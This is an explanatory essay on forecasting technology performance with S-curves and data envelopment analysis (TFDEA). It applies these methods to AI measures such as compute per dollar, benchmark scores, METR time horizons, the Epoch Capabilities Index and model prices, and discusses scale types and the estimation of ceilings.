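# Forecasting AI hardware and model performance with S-curves and frontier segments

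## The two forecasting methods and the AI measures they would be applied to

Technology forecasting uses a technology's past performance to predict its future performance. A forecaster predicts either when the technology will reach a given level of performance or what level it will have reached by a given year. For example, someone planning a data centre may want to know when a chip twice as fast will go on sale, while a regulator may want to know how capable the best AI models will be in 2030. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the term more broadly to include predicting the invention of a technology and how quickly people will adopt it. It tentatively dates the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces.

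Much of early forecasting relied on expert opinion. In the 1950s and 1960s, the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own. S-curves and frontier analysis are instead forms of extrapolation, in which the forecaster finds a pattern in past data and extends it. This works only if the factors that drove the technology in the past continue to drive it. Vanston writes in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (2003) that extrapolation is normally valid when the controlling factors are well defined and fairly constant, but is of limited value when they are changing.

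There is less evidence on how often extrapolation works than the age of the field would suggest. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolated a technology's performance and then checked the result against a hold-out sample, which is data not used in fitting. Their search returned 5,498 articles, of which they read 327 in full and kept 25. The other 302 lacked a clear account of the technique, a stated source and measure of performance, or a proper test. The search excluded theses, book chapters and studies of adoption, so the count of 25 is incomplete. Growth curves were among the most popular techniques in the 25 studies, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because so few people in the field publish their failed forecasts. Tsai and colleagues say that no method is generally accepted as the best.

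### Growth curves

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The usual form is the logistic curve, which grows fastest at its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. Yearly gains increase until that point and shrink after it.

The logistic curve comes from the study of populations. A small population with plenty of food grows in proportion to its size, and growth slows as the population fills its territory. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote down the curve in 1838 and, according to *The early origins of the logit model*, named it in 1845. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*, it was almost unused until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920. *The early origins of the logit model* describes several independent rediscoveries over those eighty years, some of them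 by chemists studying reactions whose own products speed them up.

Forecasters most often cite Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971) for extending the logistic curve from populations to technology. The paper models substitution, in which a new way of meeting a need replaces an old one, as colour television replaced black-and-white. Fisher and Pry plotted the new technology's share of the total and found that a logistic fitted the existing data remarkably well across a wide variety of cases. Their main assumption is that once the new technology has won a few per cent of the market, it will go on to replace the old one completely. Vanston recommends their method for a superior technology in a competitive business market, and the Gompertz, a different S-curve, for consumer goods.

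To fit an S-curve to performance, a forecaster has to find an upper limit. A market share cannot exceed 100%, but measures such as chip speed have no such obvious limit. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, gave the best-known account of how performance might follow an S-curve in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). In his account, researchers make slow progress while they learn the basics, fast progress once they have them, and slow progress again as the technology nears a physical limit. At that point, a rival technology with a higher limit may overtake it. Vanston lists other kinds of limits, including those of perception. Progress in screen sharpness, for example, may stop once the eye cannot resolve any more detail.

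Foster's curve has research effort on its horizontal axis, but forecasters who borrow it often use time instead. If a field triples its yearly effort, then on Foster's account it covers the same stretch of the curve in a third of the time, and a forecaster who fitted the curve to dates will predict progress much too late. Predicting a date from Foster's curve therefore also requires a forecast of effort.

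Anyone who fits an S-curve to performance therefore assumes that a single number measures what matters about the technology, and that this number has an upper limit that does not change during the forecast period.

### The frontier approach

Products are seldom best at everything. A fighter jet may be fast but unreliable, or carry a heavy load slowly. If an analyst combines these qualities into one score by giving each a fixed weight, the forecast depends on the analyst's choice of weights. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) scores each product without fixed weights, by its distance from the frontier, which is the set of products that no other product, or weighted mix of products, beats on all measures at once. DEA calculates this distance using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under a set of limits.

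Timothy Anderson, Keith Hollingsworth and Lane Inman turned this into a forecasting method, now called technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA), which they presented at a conference in Portland, Oregon, in 2001. Their paper, *Assessing the Rate of Change in the Enterprise Database System Market*, first applied the method to computer benchmarks, estimating the yearly rate of change in results for transaction processing, the kind of software that handles orders and bookings. Researchers have since tried it on microprocessors, hard disks, flat panels, airliners and battle tanks.

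Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005), in *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, illustrate the idea with American fighter jets. At first, the frontier consists only of the F80 of 1944. The F84 first flew in 1946, and the analyst measures how far it pushes the frontier out. Because two years have passed, the square root of that distance gives the yearly rate of change, the factor by which the frontier improves in a year. A new jet that does not extend the frontier does not change the estimate. The analyst repeats this for aircraft up to 1959 and uses the resulting rate to project later ones.

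Estimating when a future product will arrive then takes simple arithmetic. Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, imagine a design that performs about 1.67 times as well as the best comparable mix of products on sale in 2011. If the frontier has been improving by 15% a year, it would reach that level in about 3.7 years, in the second half of 2014. A maker that has promised the product for 2013 would have to beat the trend, so it might gain a lead over competitors or deliver late.

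Inman and colleagues also tested TFDEA in the fighter study, using the 19 jets that flew before 1960 to predict when seven later jets first flew. TFDEA's predictions were off by 4.4 years on average, compared with 6.5 years for an ordinary regression on the same four measures. The paper's conclusion describes the TFDEA results as "statistically more accurate", but with only seven aircraft, the p-values for the difference were 7% and 13.7%, depending on how one counts the errors, and neither meets the usual 5% standard. In one of its two worst misses, TFDEA put the F5E's first flight in 1979, eight years too late. The F5E had the shortest range of any plane in the data, but range was not among the four measures, so the plane looked more advanced than it was. TFDEA removes the need for fixed weights, but the analyst still has to choose what to measure.

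Another weakness of the original method was that it averaged all past progress into one rate. If one type of airliner improves quickly and another slowly, a single average will give forecasts that are too cautious for the fast type and too bold for the slow one. To address this, Lim and Anderson (2014), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting*, estimate a local rate of change for each frontier segment, a region of the frontier defined by one leading product and the products compared with it. A segment often corresponds to a product family.

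They tried this on six earlier applications with a rolling-origin test. In this test, the analyst forecasts from successive past dates, using only the data available at each date, and scores the forecasts against what followed. The local rates gave more accurate forecasts than the single average. This is a better kind of test than one split of seven aircraft, but Anderson is one of the inventors of TFDEA, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

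A forecaster who uses TFDEA needs several measures for each product and has to assume that each segment will keep improving at its past rate. Unlike an S-curve, which builds in a slowdown, TFDEA in its ordinary form has no ceiling and rules a slowdown out. Lim and colleagues describe two attempts to relax the constant-rate assumption. Shin added a growth curve to TFDEA to allow for the maturity of each attribute, and Durmusoglu and Dereli let the rate of change vary over time.

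### The AI measures

A forecaster can choose among several measures of AI progress, two of which describe the hardware. Compute per dollar is the number of arithmetic operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per second that a chip performs for each watt of power. Neither figure means much without the number format, which is the length of the numbers the chip works on. A chip generally performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so a change of format can be mistaken for an improvement in the chip.

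The remaining measures describe the models that run on the hardware. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Like a market share, it cannot exceed 100%, so an S-curve seems a natural fit. The same model can score very differently under a different harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run the test.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates this by giving models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the model can work for two hours. The horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate, such as 80%. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum.

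Every benchmark eventually becomes too easy, and models from different years have often been tested on different ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to try to address these problems. The ECI uses a statistical model to combine results from many benchmarks and estimate each AI model's capability on a common scale. An ECI score is a position on that scale, not a percentage.

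Price per token is what a developer charges customers for using a model. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for the text that the customer sends and the text that the model returns. TFDEA can handle a measure like price, where lower is better, because DEA distinguishes inputs, which a product uses up, from outputs, which it delivers. Inman and colleagues mention an earlier TFDEA study of microprocessors that counted power consumption as an input, and price could be treated the same way. A cheap model with a middling score would then be on the frontier alongside an expensive model with the best score, provided that no other model, or mix of models, matched the cheap model's score at as low a price.

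### Segments and change points

A frontier segment is a part of the market that moves at its own pace. The term does not refer to a stretch of time in which a trend's pace was different. The date at which the growth rate of a series shifts is called a change point.

Frontier segments should be kept separate because they can improve at different rates. Suppose a company sells two families of chip. Its large chips start at a speed of 100 and get 10% faster every year, while its low-power chips start at 20 and get 60% faster every year. The large chips lead on speed and the low-power chips lead on speed per watt, so both families are on the frontier from the beginning, each in a segment with its own rate of change.

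After four years the large chips have reached 146 and the low-power chips 131. After five years they have reached 161 and 210. If we plot only the fastest chip of each year, the speed record grows by 10% a year through year four, jumps to 210 in year five when the low-power chips take the lead, and then grows by 60% a year. The record has a change point even though each family has improved at a constant rate. A forecaster who knew only the records up to year four would have projected a top speed of 214 for year eight, but the low-power chips reach 859. With a separate rate for each family, the same forecaster could have predicted that the low-power chips would take the lead.

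Suppose instead that the company had sold only the large chips, and that in year four it adopted a new manufacturing process which raised their yearly improvement from 10% to 60%. The plot of records would look much like the other one. This time, though, the change point lies inside the segment, and no amount of sorting products into families would have given warning of it. A local rate of change is an estimate from the past and will be wrong for as long as it includes years from before the shift. (A change point can also affect the whole frontier at once, if the new process benefits every family.)

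The percentage growth rate of a logistic S-curve falls gradually along its whole length, and the only change at the inflection point is that the yearly gains stop getting bigger.

Real segments are rarely as clean as these. In *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, Lim, Anderson and Shott compared three routes to an exascale machine, one that performs a billion billion operations per second: hybrid systems, which pair ordinary processors with accelerator chips; multicore systems; and manycore systems, which use large numbers of simpler processor cores. Such a comparison requires knowing which kind of machine produced each data point. Published trend lines often contain only record speeds and their dates, from which an analyst can locate a change point but can't tell whether a new family of machines caused it.

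## Choosing a measure that each method can use

S-curves and frontier analysis require measures with different properties, so a measure can suit one method and be unusable in the other. A forecaster should check whether a measure has an upper bound and a true zero, whether ratios between its values are meaningful, and whether higher values are always better.

Whether zeros and ratios are meaningful depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. The same two temperatures are 50° and 68° in Fahrenheit, so their ratio depends on the unit. A ratio scale, such as price or weight, has a true zero, which means none of the quantity. Ratios on this scale stay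 the same when the unit changes, so an item that costs twice as much as another in dollars also costs twice as much in cents.

TFDEA needs a measure on a ratio scale, because it calculates the rate of change by dividing the new frontier by the old one. The measure must also be able to keep growing. An S-curve needs a measure with a ceiling, and the ordinary logistic also needs a true zero, because it rises from zero and reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling.

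DEA also assumes that more output is always better. A model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it, doesn't fit this assumption. Larger models cost more to run, so a developer who gets the same performance from fewer parameters has made progress. A lower price is always better, so the analyst can enter price as an input.

### Indices with a movable zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who estimate capability from the equation

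score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The predicted scores depend on the gap between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change them. To settle on one set of numbers, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

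Epoch AI later shifted and rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, a ratio of 1.15. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97, a ratio of 1.46 or 1.35. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves".

This affects forecast dates as well as descriptions. Suppose the best ECI score rises from 150 to 167 in one year, and a forecaster wants to predict when it will reach 200. The score has grown by a factor of 1.11, and at that yearly rate it will reach 200 in another 1.7 years. If the forecaster subtracts 100 from every score, which changes nothing about the models, the rise from 50 to 67 is a factor of 1.34, and the frontier reaches the target, now 100, in 1.4 years. If the forecaster subtracts 140 instead, it takes less than ten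 months. A straight line, at 17 points a year, gives 1.9 years whatever constant is subtracted, because it depends only on differences between scores.

An S-curve that starts from zero has the same weakness. If a forecaster puts the ECI's ceiling at 200, the inflection point is at 100. If the forecaster first subtracts 100 from every score, the ceiling is 100 and the inflection point is at 50, which is 150 on the original scale. A logistic with an adjustable floor avoids this but requires estimating one more quantity. The ECI also has no maximum, so the ceiling would be a guess.

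Halme, Joro and Koivu (1998) point out in *Dealing with Interval Scale Data in Data Envelopment Analysis* that the most widely used forms of DEA require ratio-scale data, and that interval-scale data don't qualify just because the values are positive. This warning applies to ECI scores. The scores for current models are all positive, so DEA software will still accept them and return an answer.

How much a shift distorts the scores depends on the form of DEA. An output-oriented model measures how far a product would have to raise its outputs to reach the frontier with its current inputs. An input-oriented model measures how far it could cut its inputs without losing output. In an example from the textbook chapter *Alternative DEA Models*, a unit produces 3 and the frontier produces 5 from the same input, so the unit's output-oriented score is 5/3, or 1.67. Adding 10 to every output changes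 the score to 15/13, or 1.15. The input-oriented score stays the same when outputs shift, provided the weights in each mix of products add up to one.

*Translation invariance in Data Envelopment Analysis* (1990) showed that, under the same condition, a shift does not change which products are on the frontier. An analyst can therefore use the ECI to find the frontier models. With price as the input and the ECI as the output, the analyst can also calculate how much cheaper a given level of capability has become. The price calculation fails for a model more capable than all earlier ones, because no earlier model or mix of models provides a price for comparison.

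Other repairs are less useful to a forecaster. Halme and colleagues recommend splitting an interval-scale variable into the two ratio-scale variables it is derived from, such as replacing profit with income and cost. The ECI is a statistical estimate and isn't derived from such a pair. They also discuss dividing differences by the range of the data, but that range grows as new models arrive. *Efficiency analysis to incorporate interval-scale data* proposes scoring each unit by the proportion of units that are no better than it. This avoids division, but it doesn't produce the factor that TFDEA must compound from year to year to predict a date.

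### Percentages and odds

A benchmark score has a true zero, so 40% means twice as many right answers as 20%. But the score cannot exceed 100%, which limits its growth. A frontier at 95% can grow by a factor of at most 100/95, or 1.053, so it cannot grow by 15% for even one more year. A frontier at 50% growing by 15% a year would pass 100% in year five. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts right or wrong answers. A rise from 95% to 97.5% increases right answers by 2.6% but halves the wrong ones.

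Percentages and other ratios can also distort DEA results well below the ceiling, because a weighted mix of them may describe something that nobody could buy. Suppose chips A and B each perform 100 operations a second, but A costs $10 and draws 10 watts, while B costs $50 and draws 2 watts. A offers 10 operations per second for each dollar and 10 for each watt, and B offers 2 and 50. An equal mix of these ratios is 6 per dollar and 30 per watt. But a buyer who wants 6 per dollar has to buy five of A for every B, and together those chips deliver only 11.5 per watt.

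In *Efficiency analysis with ratio measures*, Olesen, Petersen and Podinovski (2015) trace the problem to DEA's standard assumptions, which ratios generally do not satisfy, and propose new assumptions that allow for ratios. For chips, a simpler solution is to enter speed as an output and price and power as separate inputs.

Benchmark scores are safer to mix. *Data envelopment analysis with common-denominator ratio variables* (2026) proves that mixing ratios is legitimate when they all share a denominator, as the scores of two models on the same test do. A customer who sends a random half of the questions to each model can expect the average of their scores. Cost per question has the same denominator, so an analyst can use it alongside the score. Price per token has a different one, because models use different numbers of tokens to answer a question. Multiplying scores can give impossible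 values, since doubling a score of 60% gives 120%. Papaioannou and Podinovski (2023), in *Production technologies with ratio inputs and outputs*, note that percentages are therefore also inconsistent with the assumption, built into one common form of DEA, that an analyst can scale any product up or down. TFDEA multiplies scores in this way whenever it projects a frontier forward.

The usual way to remove the ceiling is to replace the score p with the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p). A score of 50% becomes 1, 80% becomes 4, and 95% becomes 19. Odds have a true zero and no upper limit, so they can grow by 15% a year indefinitely. At that rate, a score of 95% rises to 97.4% in five years, as the odds grow from 19 to 38.2.

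This repair turns TFDEA into a kind of S-curve. Suppose a score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date of the inflection point and k sets the steepness. The odds, p/(1 − p), then equal e^(k(t − t₀)), which grows by a factor of e^k every year. Conversely, if the odds grow at a constant yearly rate, the score follows a logistic curve.

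The analyst is then assuming that the floor is zero and the ceiling is 100%. But guessing gives about 25% on a four-option test, and faulty questions can hold the best attainable score below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes correcting for both by rescaling each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and the highest possible score is 1. Scores need the same adjustment before the analyst converts them to odds.

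Odds are also very sensitive near a perfect score. On a 50-question test, 48 right answers give odds of 24 and 49 give odds of 49, so one more right answer roughly doubles the odds. A perfect score has infinite odds, and no method can estimate a rate from that. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. The odds are 49 for the first result and infinite for the second.

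Using odds also brings back the problem with mixing. If one model scores 50% and another 90%, their odds are 1 and 9. DEA would assign an equal mix odds of 5, or a score of 83%, but splitting the questions evenly between the two models gives 70%. The frontier therefore lies further out than any combination of real models can reach. An analyst can avoid this with a variant called the free disposal hull, which compares each product only with other actual products.

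Using several benchmarks at once creates a further difficulty, because standard output-oriented DEA assumes that an improving product raises all its outputs by the same factor. Under the equation that Ho and colleagues use, the odds are e^(α(C − D)), so a gain of 0.55 in capability multiplies them by 1.7 on a benchmark with a slope α of 1 and by 5.2 on one with a slope of 3. Raising each benchmark's odds to the power 1/α makes these factors equal, but the slopes are estimates, and their errors carry over into the forecast.

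### The dispute over the vertical axis

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had grown by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also compared their estimates with METR's time horizons, fitting a formula to around 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The formula is time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, so the same progress is a straight line when plotted as capability and an exponential curve when plotted as time horizon.

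A forecaster using TFDEA would draw different conclusions from the ECI and the time horizon. If the ECI rises by 17 points a year from 150, its yearly growth factor falls from 1.11 to 1.10 to 1.09, and the forecaster reports a slowdown. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, as the *FAQ* says it roughly did when the ECI launched, it grows more than tenfold each year, and the forecaster reports a constant and very fast rate.

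What counts as acceleration also depends on this choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for a change of pace, so its baseline of steady progress is a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. Measured in hours, that baseline is already accelerating, and a curve that is exponential on the logarithmic scale would be double-exponential. Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up beyond steady progress in three of four capability measures.

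One response is to look for the scale on which equal steps are truly equal amounts of capability. Epoch comes close to claiming this for the ECI when it says that a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The argument against any such claim is that benchmark results cannot establish it. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The equation behind the ECI can then be written as

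score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But where C rises by 0.55 a year, A grows by a factor of 1.7. No set of scores could favour one version over the other, so the data do not show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. (Given the values chosen for WinoGrande, A is simply the predicted odds of a right answer on that test.)

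Time horizons do have a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour, but the sceptic argues that twice the time need not be twice the ability. Tasks may take people exponentially longer as they get harder, so a steady gain in skill would make the time horizon double at regular intervals. Treating hours as capability would also have the odd result that each doubling counts for as much as all the progress before it, because it adds as many hours as the whole of the previous record.

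Defenders of such measures can reply that people make decisions in dollars and hours. If compute per dollar doubles, the hardware for a fixed job costs half as much. An employer deciding whether to give a task to a model can compare the model's price with the wages for the hours a person would need. Neither calculation requires a theory of capability. The reply is strongest for hardware, because a model's time horizon at 50% success on a particular set of test tasks is only a loose guide to how much paid work it could take over.

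The sceptics are right that the data cannot show how many times more capable one model is than another, but many forecasts only concern when a model will reach a threshold, such as completing half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The actual date is the same on every scale, although the predicted date can differ, as the different dates for an ECI of 200 showed. A forecaster can extrapolate on whichever scale has given the most regular trend and then convert the result into hours or dollars. For example, Ho and colleagues extend their linear trend to October 2028 and convert it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. To find out which scale extrapolates best, the forecaster has to compare errors in predicted dates, since errors in ECI points and errors in hours have no common unit.

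Price at fixed capability is the lowest price of any model that reaches a stated capability level. Using this measure avoids most of the dispute because capability is used only to rank models, and change over time is measured in money.

The table applies the four checks to each measure. Operations per joule is the same as energy efficiency, since a watt is a joule per second.

| Measure | Upper bound? | True zero? | Do ratios mean anything? | Is more always better? | S-curve | TFDEA |
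|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | None known | Yes | Yes, at one number format | Yes, at one number format | Needs an estimated ceiling | Suitable; enter speed and price separately |
| Operations per joule | Physical limit, hard to place | Yes | Yes, at one number format | Yes, at one number format | Needs an estimated ceiling | Suitable; enter speed and power separately |
| Benchmark score | 100%, or less with faulty questions | Yes, after adjusting for guessing | Yes, but they shrink towards 1 near the top | Yes | Suitable | Fails near the top |
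| Odds of a right answer | None | Yes, after adjusting for guessing | Yes, as odds | Yes | Unnecessary; fit the score instead | Usable below a perfect score, without mixes |
| ECI | None | No | No, only differences do | Yes | Floor and ceiling are both guesses | Only as the output of an input-oriented model |
| Time horizon | None | Yes | Yes, as human working time | Yes, at one success rate | Needs an estimated ceiling | Usable, if human time is the quantity of interest |
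| Price at fixed capability | None, but cannot fall below zero | Yes | Yes | No, less is better | Needs an estimated floor | Suitable as an input |

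## Fitting an S-curve and estimating its ceiling

When a measure has no obvious ceiling, as with compute per dollar or time horizons, the forecaster has to estimate one. The long-range forecast depends mostly on that estimate, yet early data contain very little information about the ceiling.

The logistic curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is performance, t is time, L is the ceiling and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The steepness k is the growth rate when performance is far below the ceiling. If k is ln 2, or about 0.69, performance at first doubles every unit of time.

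The Gompertz curve comes from the actuary Benjamin Gompertz's work of 1825 on death rates. Its formula is

y = L · e^(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L and t₀ have the same meaning as before, but the Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50% and then takes longer to level off. Its k is the rate at which proportional growth declines.

### The steps of a fit

The forecaster first chooses a data series, which for performance is usually the record, meaning the best value that any product on sale had reached by each date. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) collected such records for 26 technologies, including lamps, printers and car batteries. When they had no figure for a year, they carried the previous record forward if a later source confirmed that nothing had changed. Otherwise, they treated the year as missing.

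If a maker overstates a product's performance, the false record stays in the series until a real product beats it. In the meantime the technology seems to have stopped improving, which can lower the fitted ceiling.

The choice of data series can greatly change the forecast. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted logistics to Microsoft's quarterly and cumulative revenue and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative version because he thought the company was filling a niche that would eventually fill up. For performance, the natural choice is the record itself, since a running total of speeds or efficiencies has no useful meaning.

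The next choice is the error model, which determines how much each miss counts. Suppose a curve misses by 5% at a value of 4 and again at a value of 400. The misses are 0.2 and 20 units, so least squares on the raw values weights the second 10,000 times as heavily. Least squares on the logarithms weights them equally, which suits a measure that grows by large factors. Sood and colleagues found that all their models generally predicted better after a log transformation.

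Modis recommends minimising chi-square. To calculate it, the forecaster divides each point's distance from the curve by that point's uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. Choosing the uncertainties is the hard part, because they have to cover departures from the trend as well as mistakes in the data. For example, we know exactly how many Nobel prizes were awarded during the worst years of the Second World War, but the number is far below the trend. Mistakes in the data can also be large. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS cases after ten years, he found that the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

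The forecaster then either fixes the ceiling in advance or estimates it along with k and t₀. Fixing it makes the fit much easier, because the logistic can be rearranged as

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

With L known, the left-hand side is a straight line in time, and ordinary regression gives k and t₀.

If L is unknown, the forecaster should try many values, refit k and t₀ for each, and record the chi-square. The values whose chi-square is within 3.84 of the lowest form an approximate 95% interval for the ceiling. This interval is often lopsided and may have no upper end, which a single "plus or minus" figure would hide. The reported confidence level also matters. Modis warns that an error of ±10% usually refers to 68% confidence, so about one result in three should fall outside it.

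If the fitted curve misses the latest record, the forecast starts with an error. Sood and colleagues shifted their curves to pass through the last known value, which generally made the predictions more accurate.

### Why early data say little about the ceiling

The growth rate of a logistic shows how visible the ceiling is at each stage. Differentiating the straight-line form above gives

(dy/dt) / y = k(1 − y/L)

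On a logistic S-curve, the relative growth rate has fallen by 1% at 1% of the ceiling, by 10% at a tenth of the ceiling, and by half at the inflection point. For a technology that at first doubles every period, the growth rate in natural-log units falls from 0.69 per period to 0.62 at a tenth of the ceiling, a drop of 0.07. If each record has an error of 10%, growth measured between two neighbouring records has an error of about 0.14, twice the size of that drop. The technology reaches its inflection point only about three periods after it reaches a tenth of the ceiling.

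Far below the ceiling, the logistic is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling L and moving the midpoint t₀ one doubling time later hardly changes the early values. A forecaster can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but can't tell whether growth will level off soon at a low ceiling or later at a high one.

Two logistic curves both start at 1 with k = ln 2, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. After three periods they are at 7.5 and 7.9, a gap of 6%, but after ten they are at 91 and 506.

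This comparison still understates the difficulty of forecasting, because a forecaster would also have to estimate k and the starting level. The last column of the table shows a third logistic that also has a ceiling of 100, but with a k of 0.755 and a starting value of 0.94 it approximates the curve with the ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100, adjusted to imitate 1,000 |
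|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 29 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 65 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 95 |

The imitation stays within 6% of the true curve from period zero to period five. With six yearly records and an uncertainty of 10% on each, its chi-square is about 1.2, well below the limit of 3.84. A forecaster in year five therefore could not rule out a ceiling of 100, even though the true one is ten times higher. A forecaster could just as easily miss a real ceiling. If the true ceiling is 100, an exponential with no ceiling fits the first six records with a chi-square of about 0.8.

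Fitting an S-curve would not be a problem if the data had no errors. Crozier notes in *Forecasting s-curves is hard* that three exact points are enough to determine the curve. She generated noisy points from a known S-curve to see how much the best fit would change as points were added. She called even this test idealistic, because real data seldom follow the chosen curve so well.

A small error in one value can make the three-point solution badly wrong or leave no solution. For example, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 can have values of 1, 3.88 and 13.9 at periods zero, two and four. The exact values give the correct ceiling, but if the last is 10% too low, the calculated ceiling is 42. If it is 10% too high, no logistic passes through all three points, because the proportional growth rate appears to rise.

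The choice of formula can matter even more than the noise. The growth rate of a Gompertz is k·ln(L/y), which falls steadily from the start, so a long stretch of nearly constant growth implies a very distant ceiling. A logistic allows the ceiling to be much nearer. If a measure rises from 1 to 10 while its growth rate falls by a tenth, the ceiling is 91 under a logistic and ten billion under a Gompertz. If the growth rate halves instead, the ceilings are 19 and 100. An interval calculated from one formula leaves out this disagreement, so a forecaster with no strong reason to prefer either curve should report both.

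### How accurate a fitted ceiling can be

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the effect of noise on a larger scale. They fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors and the share of the curve that the data covered, and published tables of the resulting uncertainty in L, k and t₀. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave almost the same rule with a confidence of 95%.)

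This result is fairly encouraging for forecasters with data up to the inflection point. But yearly gains have already peaked by then, so they learn of the slowdown only as it begins.

The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to know whether the data cover half of the curve. The fitted ceiling is a poor substitute. In the table, the imitation curve is at 29 in period five, so it seems to have covered 29% of its range, but the true curve has covered only 3%. The rule also assumes that the technology follows a logistic curve, so it does not guard against the gap between 91 and ten billion.

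Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. According to Modis, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This probably reduces the bias, but the choice of fit is a matter of judgement, and the result has no known confidence level.

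Even after this correction, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later. Two critics, Golden and Zantek, published the miss. Modis replied that the error was within the range his tables gave at 95% confidence. He is right that one miss of this size doesn't discredit the tables. But the error was in the direction of the bias he had tried to remove, and a planner would have learned rather little from a forecast with such a wide interval.

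### Taking the ceiling from outside the data

Knowing the ceiling in advance makes the inflection point much easier to date. Suppose a forecaster has the first six records from the logistic with a ceiling of 100, again with errors of 10%. These data are compatible with endless exponential growth if the ceiling is unknown, but a forecaster who knows it is 100 can date the inflection point to within about 0.4 of a period either way, at 95% confidence. The forecaster then only has to estimate k and t₀, which the data constrain much better than they constrain the ceiling.

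Some measures, such as test scores and market shares, have a ceiling by definition. Others have a physical limit. For example, a lamp's efficiency is measured in lumens of visible light per watt of power. The lumen is defined so that a lamp converting all its power into pure green light would produce 683 lumens per watt, and no lamp can exceed that.

But a physical limit is only an upper bound, and progress may stop well before it. The limit for white light is lower than for green light, and depends on how well the lamp has to show colours. The limit for incandescent lamps is much lower still, because the filament melts if it gets too hot. A forecaster who used 683 lumens per watt as the ceiling for them would have predicted decades of progress that incandescent lamps could not achieve. In the worked example, using a ceiling of 1,000 when the true ceiling is 100 gives a forecast of 506 for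 period ten, when the right answer is 91.

A ceiling from outside the data is useful if it applies to the same technology as the records and if products can come close to it. A limit many times higher than today's record has almost no effect on a short forecast, because a logistic curve is nearly exponential that far below its ceiling. In that case the forecaster may as well fit an exponential and state that growth cannot continue past the limit.

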